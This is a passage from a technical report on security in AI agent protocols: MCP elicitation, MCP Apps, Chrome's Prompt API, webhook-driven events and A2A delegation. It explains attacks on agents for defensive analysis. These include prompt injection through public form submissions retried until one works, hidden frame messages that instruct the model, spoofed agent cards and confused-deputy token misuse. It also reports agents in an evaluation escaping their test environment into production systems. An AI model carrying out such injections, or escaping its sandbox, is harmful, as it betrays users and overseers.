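Security specialists have begun to treat elicitation as a threat. Cecchetti (2026) included "malicious elicitation" in the abstract of a conference talk on attacks against MCP. Cecchetti chairs a threat-modelling group at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. The security company Akamai says the July 2026 revision ended unsolicited prompts from servers, but warns of phishing "through trusted AI experiences". Neither warning includes a measurement of how often people fall for such attacks.

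### Moving secrets to the browser

The first version of elicitation, in June 2025, barred servers from asking for sensitive information. This was a problem for honest servers that need access to other services, such as one that needs GitHub's permission to manage a user's code. Barbettini and Dawson (2025) argued in *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* that without a standard way to get such permission, servers would resort to unsafe workarounds such as asking for API keys in forms. Their proposal became URL mode in the November 2025 revision.

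In URL mode, the server sends a web address instead of a form. An exchange in which the summariser needs an API key would go like this:

1. The client calls the tool, and the server replies with a link and a message explaining it.
2. The host shows the full address and asks whether to open it.
3. The developer agrees, and the link opens in a browser that neither the host nor the model can inspect.
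4. The developer enters the key on the web page, which sends it to the server.
5. The client repeats its call, and the server checks whether it has received the key.

"Accept" here means only that the user agreed to open the link, which is narrower than its meaning in a form. The user might close the page before finishing the task, so the server has to check for completion itself. The November 2025 revision let the server notify the client when the task was finished, but the Model Context Protocol's maintainers removed that message in July 2026 because the client now gets the outcome by repeating the call.

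URL mode keeps the key out of the conversation, the host's logs and the model's prompt, so a later prompt injection can't extract it from the model. The server still receives the key, so this mode protects against leaks on the host's side but not against a dishonest server.

A dishonest server could also send a link to a fake sign-in page. The client must therefore show the whole address and get the user's explicit consent before fetching anything from it. Fetching a page for a preview would let the server direct the user's machine to any address, perhaps one inside a company's private network.

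The client should also highlight the domain, the part of the address that identifies the site. In "github.com.example.net", the domain is example.net, even though the address begins with "github.com". The client should warn about addresses containing Punycode, an encoding for international characters that attackers can use to register names with look-alike letters. Both measures are only recommendations, and they depend on people reading an address closely in the middle of another task.

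Links in forms should not be clickable. Barbettini and Dawson explain that if links are allowed in only one place, a host can refuse to make them clickable anywhere else.

Even an honest server can put its users at risk. The specification describes an attack in which Alice, a malicious user, starts a sign-in on a server that Bob also uses:

1. Alice's client receives a link for connecting an outside account.
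2. Alice sends the link to Bob instead of opening it.
3. Bob recognises the server, opens the link and signs in to Bob's own account.
4. The server assumes that Alice completed the sign-in and attaches the access to Alice's account.

Alice can now reach Bob's account through the server. A prompt on Alice's screen could not prevent this, because Alice is the attacker, and Bob's host never showed him a prompt. The server must therefore confirm that the person who opens the link is the person who made the call. It can do this by first sending users to its own page, which checks who is signed in before passing them on.

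The safer design conflicts slightly with the advice about domains, because its consent prompt shows the server's own domain, which the user may never have seen before. Barbettini and Dawson's original example linked straight to github.com, which most developers would recognise.

### Whether a link to the user's action helps

SEP-2260 claims that people understand a question better when it follows from their own action, but the Model Context Protocol working group offered no user study to support this. The group's scan of GitHub shows only how programmers used the feature.

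Research on phone permissions offers an indirect test, because newer versions of Android ask for a permission while the app is running, often just as the app needs it. In *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people for six weeks. The participants accepted 84% of requests and said they were comfortable with 90% of the permissions they had granted. One of the main factors in their decisions was whether they expected the app to need the permission. This supports the working group, since users can more easily compare a request with what they expect when it follows from their own action.

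*Explanation Beats Context* (Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment in which 473 people used mock-up apps. The timing of a request affected people's decisions less when the app also gave a reason for it. In MCP, the server writes the reason, so a hostile server can supply one that may influence the user more than the request's timing does.

Context can also help an attacker. A GitHub sign-in request would look odd if it appeared from nowhere, but it looks normal just after the developer has asked for a summary of a private GitHub project. The rule still allows a request in that more plausible setting, although it blocks one that appears from nowhere.

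The rule also doesn't require the host to show the user which call led to a question. This omission matters most when the agent has made dozens of calls by itself.

The benefit to honest servers is clearer. Some used to ask users to sign in as soon as a client connected. The working group now encourages servers to wait until a call needs the information, so the user can compare the request with the call that prompted it.

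By contrast, a proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, requires an agent to state whether its question belongs to a session, a tool call or a request. The agent can send the question directly, without waiting for the client to repeat a call. An MCP host could give its users at least as much context, because it can already match a question to the call that led to it. It could display the tool's name, the file involved and the user's last message beside the form.

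## Browser security rules for untrusted callers

Web browsers have handled untrusted callers for decades. A news page may include an advertisement from one company and a video player from another, and both can run code on the reader's machine. Browser makers developed rules that keep each company's code separate and limit what it can request. These rules now also apply to callers of AI models, such as interfaces that a tool server displays inside a chat and web pages that prompt a model built into the browser.

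### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

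Hardy found no simple check that would have prevented this. The compiler couldn't refuse to write in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. Refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority.

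Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user without permission to change the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

The web version of the problem is cross-site request forgery. When a user signs in to a bank's website, the site stores a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser attaches to later requests to the bank. The user then opens a malicious page, and a script on it submits a hidden form that orders a transfer. The browser attaches the cookie, so the order seems to come from the user. The browser is the deputy here, because it sent the malicious page's order with the user's authority.

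A bank can put an unpredictable token in its own forms and reject any order that lacks it. The malicious page can't include the token because it can't read it. The token works like a capability, since only the bank's own pages can pass it on. Browsers can also leave cookies out of requests that start on other sites.

MCP servers can have the same flaw. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes a server that connects many clients to an outside service under a single identity. A user approves the connection once, and the service stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers a new client with the server and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips its approval page, and the attacker receives a code that gives access to the user's account. The server must therefore ask the user to approve each client separately.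 Its approval page must also block forged requests and must not load inside another site's page, where an attacker could disguise its buttons.

### Two kinds of caller

MCP Apps is an extension that lets a server supply an interface along with a tool. The summariser could use it to show a clickable map of the project's files. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the host fetches the interface when it calls the tool and displays it in a sandboxed frame, which is a restricted web page inside the host's page. The host then passes the tool's arguments and results to the interface.

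Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the proposal for the extension in November 2025. The proposal drew on OpenAI's similar system for apps in ChatGPT. Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* lists a stable specification dated 26 January 2026. ChatGPT now supports the extension's main messages, according to OpenAI's *Reference*. The extension was still optional in December 2026. A client uses it only if both sides declare support, according to Model Context Protocol's list of supporting clients.

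Chrome's Prompt API lets scripts on a web page send prompts to Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the user's computer. Bogadi (2026), in *Intent to Ship*, proposed releasing the API to all websites in Chrome 148, and Google did so in May 2026. The first release covered desktop computers and some Chromebooks.

A news site could use the Prompt API to summarise its articles. Its script would write the system prompt and messages, as a server does in MCP sampling, and get the completion back. The user doesn't review the prompt, although MCP recommends such a review for sampling. There is no charge per token, but the model uses the computer's processor and battery, and Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) lists at least 22 GB of free storage as a requirement.

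### The same-origin policy

A browser identifies code by its origin, meaning the protocol, host name and port number in its web address. Under the same-origin policy, a script can read pages, cookies and stored data from its own origin but not from others. The policy restricts reading more than sending, so a malicious page can submit a form to a bank but can't read the token in the bank's own form.

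MCP Apps relies on this separation. According to Model Context Protocol, the sandbox stops the summariser's frame from reading the host's page, cookies or stored data, and from redirecting that page to another address. The server must also declare the outside origins from which its interface loads material. OpenAI blocks clipboard access and pop-up dialogs in ChatGPT's frames, and disables nested frames by default.

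These restrictions keep the developer's conversation out of the frame even if the server is hostile, but they can't prevent an attack through data that an honest server displays. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, describes an attacker who uses an MCP tool to store a malicious script, which runs when another user views the stored data in the app's interface. Kale reports no demonstration, but websites have had this weakness for many years. Although the sandbox would keep the script out of the host's page, the script could still send any message that the server's frame can send.

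The browser also keeps the news site's prompts separate from those of other sites. Chrome's developers told reviewers that the model has no access to local user data and is not trained on it. The completion can therefore reveal only what the site put in its prompt and what the model learned in training, as with a sampling request when the host adds nothing to it.

### Origin checks on messages

Frames from different origins can still exchange messages through a browser function called postMessage. The exchange has three steps:

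1. The sender names the origin that should receive the message, and the browser drops the message if the receiving page has a different one.
2. The browser attaches the sender's true origin, which the sender can't forge.
3. The receiver's code compares that origin with the ones it expects before acting on the message.

The browser doesn't enforce the third step, so a page that skips it can accept messages from anyone. Some sandboxed frames have no usable origin, which the browser reports as "null", so the receiver has to check which frame sent the message.

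An MCP Apps frame communicates with the host in this way. Its most important messages are these:

| Message | Effect | Limits on the host's side |
|---|---|---|
| tools/call | Calls one of the server's tools | The host can require approval, and refuses tools that the server has not made available to apps |
| ui/message | Posts a message in the conversation | The host can reject it |
| ui/update-model-context | Gives the model text to use later | The host keeps only the latest update and usually holds it until the next user message |

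The limits are weaker than they look. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the MCP Apps extension lets hosts require approval for a tool call from a frame, but doesn't oblige them to. The server itself decides which tools are available to apps, and by default a tool is available to both the model and the app, according to nanohub-mcp's third-party guide, *MCP Apps (interactive ui:// resources)*. Hosts can inspect an interface's code before displaying it, but the code may load new data afterwards.

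According to Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiUpdateModelContextRequest*, a context update waits for the next user message, and a ui/message from the frame counts as a user message. A frame could therefore easily avoid the delay by sending an update and then a ui/message to deliver it.

In practice, ui/message is a callback, because it can make the agent respond without the user typing anything. It is more powerful than a sampling request because the message enters the developer's own conversation, with its history and tools. The rule that ties completion requests to an originating call doesn't cover ui/message, and the frame can stay active long after the summariser has returned its result.

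Users may not see these messages either. OpenAI's documentation describes an older ChatGPT function that posts a message "authored by the component". In *Ui/message host implementation changed from window.openai.sendFollowUpMessage*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, an app maker who had designed many apps around these messages being invisible complains that they now appear in the chat. In *Widget-originated ui/message now renders full message text in transcript (previously hidden)*, a second developer found that they appeared on the web but remained hidden in the phone apps.

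Both developers regarded the visible text as a fault, understandably, because a long list of answers makes a chat hard to read. But a hidden message lets an app's author give the model instructions that the user can't check. A host could show a one-line notice with the app's name and let the user expand it to read the message.

The Prompt API does not need messages between frames, but a page that accepts them can still become a confused deputy. If the news site's script passes any message it receives to the model, an advertisement that has no access to the model can use it through the site. The script can prevent this by checking the sender's origin.

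### Permissions that a page passes to a frame

A web page must pass on its permission before a frame from another origin can use features such as the camera. The Prompt API applies the same rule to the model, through a permission named "language-model". By default, only the page in the main window and frames from its own origin can use the model. The page must also be loaded over an encrypted connection.

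*Permissions-Policy*, a page in Mozilla's MDN web documentation, explains how a company could grant access to one outside frame. The company's server sends a header that lists the permitted origins, and the page adds an "allow" attribute to the frame. A frame whose origin is missing from the header gets no access, even if it has the attribute. If the server sends no header, the attribute alone is enough.

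Because this arrangement blocks access by default, it can inconvenience honest developers. In *Possible issue with new frame permissions in regards to Built-in AI*, Camden (2025) reports that demos on CodePen, a site that runs users' code in frames, stopped working until CodePen passed on the permission. CodePen then found that this change produced console messages for all its Chrome users.

The system also excludes background scripts known as web workers because, according to Google, the browser would have to establish which page is responsible for each worker before checking the permission. Before July 2026, MCP had a similar gap, as a server could request a completion that wasn't tied to any call.

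According to Model Context Protocol, an MCP Apps interface can ask the host for browser features such as the microphone or camera. If the host is a web page in Chrome, the summariser's frame can't use Chrome's model unless the host also passes on permission to use it. No browser permission controls posting to a conversation, so the host's own software has to decide whether a frame may send a ui/message. It could reasonably refuse by default.

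### A recent user action

Some browser features work only within a few seconds of a click or key press, which is why most pages can't open pop-up windows by themselves. According to MDN's *Using the Prompt API*, a page also needs a recent click or key press to create a session with the model, as a precaution against apps that would use the model without any user interaction.

The actual rule may be narrower. Searchfox's *Writer Create User Activation*, a browser test for the related Writer API, requires a user action when the browser still has to download the model. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *Prompt API*, applies the same underlying rules to both features. If Chrome applies the narrower rule to both, a page could start new sessions without a click once the model is on the machine.

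This affects how well the rule protects the user's computer. In August 2025 the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews designs for the web, warned that a site could use visitors' machines to answer other people's prompts. W3C TAG's *Prompt API* (2025) records the warning and the reply from Domenic Denicola of the Chrome team, who pointed to existing safeguards and several errors in the review. The TAG apologised and reopened the review, so the warning was not its final position. Still, the incentive to use someone else's model is the same as in sampling.

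Even the strict version of the rule shows only that somebody is present. A reader who clicks "next page" has acted recently but hasn't agreed to run a model. Marcos Cáceres, who drafted the TAG's comment, also suggested that the browser ask the user before downloading a 4 GB model and state how much storage would remain.

MCP's requirement of an originating call is even weaker, since the model often makes that call itself. A web-based host could add a stricter check for frames by refusing any ui/message that doesn't follow a click. The host could detect the click because browsers count a click inside a frame as recent activity for the surrounding page too.

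### What other browser makers objected to

The main objection to the Prompt API was about compatibility, not access by untrusted pages. According to daily.dev's summary, Mozilla expected developers to write prompts for the quirks of Chrome's model, making their sites work badly elsewhere. It also objected that Chrome's version requires users to accept Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. Mozilla proposed more experiments through browser extensions before any standard.

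Microsoft had helped develop the API and planned to release it in its Edge browser with a different model. In May 2026 Alex Russell of the Edge team wrote that Edge would switch the feature off for now and continue its trial. Russell worried that sites would break when the model changed, because a page can't request a particular version. Reilly Grant, from the Chrome team, replied that the browser should choose the model, since users would otherwise have to download a large one for each site.

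WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, had given no position when Google proposed the release in April. *Lazy and Prompt* (Hoizey, 2026) quotes the web designer Matthias Ott, who by 7 May described both WebKit and Mozilla as opposed. As of August 2026, MDN's *Prompt API* listed two browser makers as opposed and still classed the feature as experimental.

The people who approve new features for Chrome's engine accepted part of the criticism. On 22 May they wrote that there was "significant cause for concern" about whether sites would work across browsers, and asked for an open set of tests. On 11 June the W3C group behind the API resolved that browsers must use a permissively licensed model, supplied by the browser or the operating system. The group left the exact licence criteria for later, according to the minutes, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). The resolution addresses Mozilla's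 complaint about Google's terms but does little about model quirks.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Much of the browser's approach works for MCP. A host can identify which server or frame sent each request. It can return a completion only to the server that requested it, and it can grant permissions to each server separately.

A tool's questions to the user could also follow the web's example. At the June meeting, the W3C group discussed WebMCP, a proposal that lets web pages offer tools to agents. The group agreed to start with a mode in which the page collects the user's answer. The user would then see the question on the site it came from, rather than in a form drawn by the host.

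The comparison with browsers fails when text from several sources enters one model context. A browser can keep the bank's page and the malicious page in separate memory. In a developer's conversation, an email from one server and a ui/message from another are in the same input, and the model uses both to produce each word of its answer. An origin label in that input is also just text, so it can't isolate one source from the other.

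The Prompt API mostly avoids this problem because each page has its own session. The danger came up in the TAG's May 2025 discussion, where one member said Chrome's team preferred not to use the operating system's model, partly because it might put input from different sites into a shared context that was "not origin-aware".

The browser analogy is arguably misleading. Model Context Protocol's announcement of MCP Apps lists a "well-understood security model" among the benefits of sandboxed frames. That is true of the host's page, but a reader might assume that the frame also protects the conversation. Even if a frame can't read the developer's email, it can post an instruction that leads the model to fetch and reveal it.

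An origin identifies the site that sent a prompt but not who wrote the text in it, so it can also give false confidence within a single site. For example, a news site that summarises readers' comments puts text from strangers into its own prompt. Denicola argued that prompt injection was not a concern for the Prompt API, because the site's developer supplies the prompts, but this reasoning does not cover the readers' comments.

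Defenders of the analogy can reply that browsers don't judge content either. The same-origin policy limits what scripts can reach, whether or not they are malicious. Cross-site request forgery worked even though browsers kept sites' data apart, and the remedy was to make each request carry evidence of where it came from. A host can apply the same idea outside the model, in ordinary software that checks each tool call before running it.

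This reply is right about where to put the checks, but the host still has to know whose authority a tool call should use. The programmers of Hardy's compiler knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote a user's debugging output, so they could have given each its own capability. After a model has read the developer's request, an email and the summariser's message, the host can't reliably tell which of them led to a tool call. It can assume any of them might have, which would block a lot of legitimate work, or keep the sources in separate contexts from the start.

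## Events that start an agent without the user

An app's interface can post a message in a chat only while the host has the interface open, but an event can start the agent after the user has left, because the user gave permission in advance by subscribing.

The Events extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), SEP-3415, standardises this arrangement. A server lists the events it can report, and a client subscribes to the ones it wants. According to MCP's list of proposals, SEP-3415 was created on 5 October 2026 and was marked "Final" by late November.

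The "Final" status applies to the proposal, and the extension itself may still change. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, an extension enters beta when its proposal is accepted. Its maintainers can still make breaking changes during beta but should do so rarely. To become stable, the extension needs another proposal, a conformance test and two independent implementations that work together, one client and one server. The list shows only one proposal for Events, so the extension is probably in beta. Every extension is off by default, so a host is exposed only if its developer has chosen to support Events.

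The clearest account of how these events work comes from *Add Events design sketch proposal* (pja-ant, 2026), submitted in April, and from products that follow the drafts. The final design may differ in detail.

### Three ways to deliver an event

The sketch lets a server offer up to three delivery methods for each type of event and makes none of them mandatory.

| Method | How the event reaches the client | What happens during an interruption |
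|---|---|---|
| Polling | The client asks at intervals what has changed | The client can catch up later if the server keeps a history |
| Stream | The client opens a connection and the server sends events over it | Delivery stops when the connection closes |
| Webhook | The server sends an HTTP request to an address that the client supplied | The server can try again until the address responds or the subscription expires |

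Polling and streams are easier to secure because the client opens every connection. A webhook needs an address that accepts messages from outside, so the host has to check that each message comes from the server it subscribed to. Any of the three can lead to an unattended run, since the host decides what to do with each event.

### One event, from a saved file to a model run

Smithery, a platform that connects agents to MCP servers, supports only webhooks. Suppose that on Friday the developer tells the host to write a new summary whenever somebody changes the billing project. The times here are invented, and the model run in step 6 is up to the host, but the rest follows Smithery's documentation:

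1. At 17:00 the client subscribes. It sends the event's name, the project's name, a web address belonging to the host and a secret for signing messages. The server replies that the client must renew by 17:00 on Saturday.
2. At 09:00 on Saturday a colleague saves a file, and the service that stores the project notifies the summariser's server.
3. The server writes a message with an ID, a timestamp and the details of the change. It signs all three with HMAC, the method that can also seal a request state, and sends the message to the host's address.
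4. The host recomputes the signature with its own copy of the secret. It rejects the message if the signatures differ or the timestamp is too old, and ignores it if it has already accepted the same ID.
5. The host saves the event and then confirms receipt.
6. The host combines the developer's instruction with the details of the change and runs the model, which calls the summariser.
7. Before 17:00 the client subscribes again with the same details, which extends the deadline. It can replace the secret at the same time.

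In step 5, the host saves the event before confirming receipt. If it confirmed first and then crashed before saving, the server would not resend the event. The server retries when it gets no confirmation, so the same event can arrive more than once. Smithery tells developers to discard duplicates by ID. A host that skips this check could run the agent twice for one change.

In the April sketch, the server's development kit keeps webhook subscriptions in memory, so a restart erases them. The client's next renewal restores its subscription, and the client can identify the last event it received to recover any it missed. Smithery doesn't recover missed events and sends only those that occur after the client subscribes.

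Smithery's signature covers the ID, the timestamp and the body, and a separate header identifies the subscription. The header lets a host receive events from many servers at one address, but the host should use a different secret for each subscription. If it gave the same secret to the summariser and an email server, a hostile summariser that had the email subscription's identifier could sign a false message that the host would accept as a new email.

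A valid signature shows that an event's sender holds the signing secret, but not who wrote the text in the event. The author may be a colleague, a customer or a stranger.

### Early adoption

OpenAI announced event support for ChatGPT plugins at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, six days before the date on SEP-3415. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级* (杨, 2026), OpenAI's example was a project board where ChatGPT can respond to a new task by reading the linked documents and drafting a plan, even if the user is away. OpenAI's guide for plugin authors covers event subscriptions and webhook delivery.

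On 7 October, the web hosting company Netlify added events that can trigger ChatGPT automations. Users connect Netlify, then ask ChatGPT to subscribe to successful deployments, failed builds or new form submissions (Firerun, *Netlify Events Can Now Trigger ChatGPT Automations*, 2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had its first event by 26 October, the date of *Cloudflare wakes an agent with its first MCP event* (2026).

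Sanity, which makes content management software, tried both webhooks and streaming. *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)* (Shapiro, 2026) describes a ChatGPT shopping assistant that monitored a demonstration store. The assistant alerted the user when the price of a blouse rose from $148 to $248, which put an outfit over budget, and again when the price fell.

Streaming was harder because no MCP client supported it, so Sanity added it to Pi, an open-source program for running agents. In the demonstration, an agent is updating product descriptions when a person opens one and starts typing. An event alerts the agent, which waits for the person to finish and then continues. Without the event, the agent could have overwritten the person's work. Events can therefore prevent some mistakes, but in October few hosts could receive them as a stream.

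### What an outsider gains

The originating-call rule in Model Context Protocol's SEP-2260 doesn't cover events, because they are notifications.

A hostile server could use events to get around much of that rule. For example, the summariser could report a false change every minute. Each report starts the agent, the agent calls the summariser as instructed, and the server responds with a request for a completion. Every request belongs to a genuine call, but the server controls when the call happens. This works only if the host still supports sampling and the user's instruction leads the agent back to the same server.

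In other ways, an event gives the server less control and information than sampling does. The user writes the instruction, the server supplies only the details of the change, and the model's answer doesn't automatically return to the server. But an agent that responds to an event usually needs some of the host's tools, which a sampling request can run without, and the agent may use them while nobody is watching.

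Even if the server isn't hostile, anyone who can cause the event may be able to start the agent. With Netlify's form submissions, that could be any visitor to a public website. Firerun calls forms the riskier use of these events because submissions contain visitors' data. I'd worry at least as much about the visitor's control over the agent, because the visitor writes text that the model will read and decides when the model reads it.

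One of Netlify's suggested automations reviews new submissions and flags those that need a follow-up. A visitor could send an ordinary enquiry with an added instruction to forward the other enquiries to an outside address. The attack would fail if the model ignored the instruction or had no tool for sending messages. But the visitor can try again with different wording, and each submission starts another run. If each attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds would be:

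1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 submissions would succeed about 63% of the time. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a model that resists one version will probably resist similar ones. Still, a low success rate in single-attempt tests gives little protection to an agent that strangers can start as often as they like. Each attempt also uses the owner's tokens.

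Scheduled agents also run with nobody present and read the same untrusted forms, so one that runs hourly could follow the same instruction. But an hourly schedule allows only 24 runs a day, whereas the visitor determines the number of event-driven runs unless the host limits it.

An agent can also trigger itself by accident. If the developer's agent saves its new summary in the billing project, the server may report that as a change, which starts another run and produces another summary. A limit on rounds within one run wouldn't stop this, because each event starts a new run. The host could ignore changes made by its own agent if the event identifies who made them. It could also set one budget for the whole subscription.

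### Whether a subscription outlives its access token

A client normally subscribes to events by presenting an access token, a string that proves it may act for the user. Tokens often expire within hours, and the user or an employer can revoke them sooner. One argument against webhooks is that the subscription becomes a separate credential, because the server has stored an address and a description of what to send there, and can keep sending after the token stops working.

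The delivery method affects when the server checks a user's access. With polling, the server can check the token every time the client asks for new events. With a stream, it may check the token only when the connection opens. With a webhook, the client presents no token at delivery, so the server has to check separately whether the user still has access.

Smithery's mandatory renewal limits the problem. If the server checks the token at each renewal, a subscription can outlast the token by at most one renewal period. For example, the client might subscribe at 17:00 on Friday, and the developer's employer might revoke access five minutes later. With a 24-hour renewal deadline, the server could keep sending details of the billing project until 17:00 on Saturday. With a one-hour deadline, the leak would last 55 minutes. A server that also checked the user's access before each delivery could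 stop the leak immediately.

Before notifications pause, Microsoft Graph (the interface to Microsoft's cloud services) warns subscribers that they need to reauthorise their subscription, according to Hookdeck's *Microsoft Graph webhooks*.

The argument is therefore strong against subscriptions that never expire but much weaker against short ones. For both ChatGPT and SEP-3415, its strength depends on how long a subscription can last without renewal and whether the server must recheck access before it sends anything. Even a long subscription allows less than an access token, because it delivers only matching events to a fixed address and can't call tools or read other data.

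Anyone who holds the signing secret can send the host events that appear genuine. Revoking the access token doesn't change the secret, so the host must also delete the secret. Otherwise, a former server could continue to start the agent.

### Filters, renewal and revocation

A narrow subscription reduces both the data that leaves the server and the number of people who can start the agent. In an example from Smithery's documentation, a client that watches two workspaces in the note-taking service Notion needs a separate subscription for each. The April sketch lets servers define filters as part of the subscription. Because the server applies these filters, the host should also check each event against them.

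Filtering events by author is often more useful than filtering them by subject, because a stranger can put any subject in a form but usually can't make a change under a colleague's account.

Expiry gives users limited protection because the client can renew a subscription without asking them. A subscription with a one-day deadline could continue for years on a single approval. The deadline removes subscriptions that the client has abandoned, but the client can keep renewing one that the user no longer wants. A host could set its own end date, perhaps after 30 days, then show the user how often the subscription had started the agent and ask whether to continue.

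To cancel a subscription in Smithery's system, the client sends the event's name, its parameters and the delivery address. The server then removes any webhook it registered with the outside service. A hostile server might ignore the cancellation, so the host should stop accepting the subscription's events and delete the subscription's secret without waiting for a reply. It should also cancel any queued runs from that subscription.

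### Permissions when nobody is present

Approval settings designed for a conversation can work badly in an unattended run. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT began letting users choose whether connected apps ask for permission always, before making changes, or only before important changes. An agent that had to ask every time would stop until the user came back, while one that asked only before important changes could make smaller ones with nobody watching.

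The same problem arises in a draft Model Context Protocol (MCP) extension for transferring files. The host asks the user before sending a file, but when no user is present, the draft leaves the decision to "agent policy".

A sensible policy would let the agent read the material the subscription covers and prepare a draft, but leave sending, deleting and publishing until the user returns. OpenAI's project-board example fits this policy because it ends with a plan for someone to read. However, the policy would delay automations that are meant to act immediately, such as one that reverses a faulty deployment at night. For those, the user could approve one specific action in advance instead of giving the agent all the permissions it has when the user is present.

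The host also needs to know what each tool does. OpenAI's *Plugins* documentation requires developers to label any tool that changes data or sends it elsewhere, so that ChatGPT can ask for confirmation. Wrong or missing labels are a common reason OpenAI rejects plugins. Even a correctly labelled read-only tool can leak information, because its operator sees the search terms. A policy for unattended runs should therefore restrict which servers the agent can contact as well as which tools can make changes.

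### Checking webhook addresses

Webhooks also create a risk for the server, because it sends requests to an address that the subscriber chose. A malicious subscriber could supply the address of a machine inside the server's private network that the subscriber couldn't reach directly, an attack called server-side request forgery. The subscriber could also supply a stranger's address and have the server flood it with events.

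Before the workplace chat service Slack sends events to a web address, it checks who controls that address. Slack's *url_verification event* describes the check, in which Slack sends a random string to the address and expects the same string back. A stranger's website would normally fail, so Slack would never start sending it events.

Testing an address for event delivery sends a request to it, so a server that tests a private address has already contacted the machine it was supposed to avoid. The server should first look up the address and refuse it if it is private. It should also refuse redirects, which could send an approved request somewhere else. A domain name can point to a different machine later, so the server has to check again for a private address each time it delivers an event.

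## Delegation between agents and responsibility for the result

An agent that starts while the user is away can also hand part of the work to another company's agent. That agent may send back questions or call further tools. At each handover, the receiving party acts on somebody's authority but can usually check only part of where that authority came from.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a standard for handovers between agents. It reached version 1.0 in March 2026, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity and discovery software for agents.

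### One task across several companies

Suppose the developer asks for a user guide to the billing project. The host's agent gives the writing to a documentation agent, which uses the summariser:

1. The host's agent reads the documentation agent's card, a published description of its skills, address and security requirements, and sends it the request.
2. The documentation agent opens a task and gives it an ID.
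3. The project has two versions in use, so the documentation agent sets the task's state to "input required" and asks which version the guide should describe.
4. The host's agent answers in a new message with the same task ID. It can ask the developer or let its own model choose.
5. The documentation agent calls the summariser through MCP.
6. The summariser reads the files from the service that stores the developer's code.
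7. The documentation agent receives the summary, finishes the guide and sends it to the host.

| Step | Whose authority the sender uses | What the receiver can verify |
|---|---|---|
| Host sends the request | The developer's or the host maker's, depending on the credential | That the credential is valid, but not what the developer typed |
| Host answers the question | The same | That an authorised client answered, but not whether a person did |
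| Documentation agent calls the summariser | Its own, or part of the developer's | That the token is meant for the summariser, if the server uses MCP's authorisation rules |
| Summariser reads the files | Its own, or a smaller part of the developer's | That the token permits the read, but not that the guide needs it |

The second row is easy to misread because A2A describes "input required" as a need for more user input, and every client message has the role "user". The role shows only the message's direction. If the host's model guesses the version number, the documentation agent receives the guess in the same form as an answer from the developer. MCP's sampling requests have a similar problem, since the server's text can arrive in the user's role.

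*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes an attack called shadowing, in which a false agent card copies a trusted one and changes only the address. A2A lets agents sign their cards, so a client that checks the signature would notice the change. But the signature doesn't show that the company behind the card can be trusted with the developer's files, so the host has to decide that separately.

### When the second agent needs permission

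The documentation agent might need permission instead of information. A2A has a separate "auth required" state for this. The client can handle the request itself or, if it is an agent working on someone else's task, put its own task in the same state and pass the request up. The request can therefore reach a person through a chain of paused tasks.

AGNTCY gives the example of an engineer who asks an agent to find out why an online checkout has slowed down, and to fix it if that's safe. The agent delegates to a specialist agent, which proposes restarting the payment service. Both tasks pause, and the engineer sees this proposal alongside the original request. This is better than most approval prompts because the engineer can compare a specific action with its purpose.

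A2A leaves the scope, duration and revocation of an approval to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an extension. According to AGNTCY, the current draft forbids agents from treating the change of state as permission for anything. They also can't assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task.

A2A also has no standard field for the operation a client wants. The receiving agent infers this from ordinary text, so a rule such as "never restart the payment service" cannot be enforced precisely until the agent calls a tool. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the skill, actions and resources it expects to use. The declaration could only reduce the client's permissions, since otherwise a client could grant itself new ones by declaring them. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension, and AGNTCY did not yet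 issue permissions tied to a single task.

AGNTCY argues that agents need permissions for each task rather than broad permissions of their own. It cites an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident only partly supports the argument, because the agents escaped through an unknown software flaw, which narrower permissions would not fix.

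If a credential passes back down the chain of agents inside A2A messages, every agent along the way can read it. The A2A specification therefore recommends sending it directly to the agent that needs it over a separate secure channel.

### Why a server can't forward its token

The summariser needs access to the developer's files, and the simplest way to get it would be to forward the access token it received. The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 forbids this and requires servers to reject any token not issued specifically for them.

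Forwarding a token makes the logs misleading. The code-storage service would log requests that seem to come from another program, and an investigator might never learn that the summariser was involved. Forwarding can also bypass limits that depend on who is calling. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use the token at the others, as the Model Context Protocol security guidance points out.

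But the rule has a large gap. In the November 2025 revision, authorisation was optional for Model Context Protocol implementations, and servers that communicated with the client through a local process were told to take credentials from their environment instead. A summariser on the developer's own machine might therefore use the developer's saved password or key, and the code-storage service could not then distinguish the summariser's requests from the developer's.

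### Impersonation and delegation

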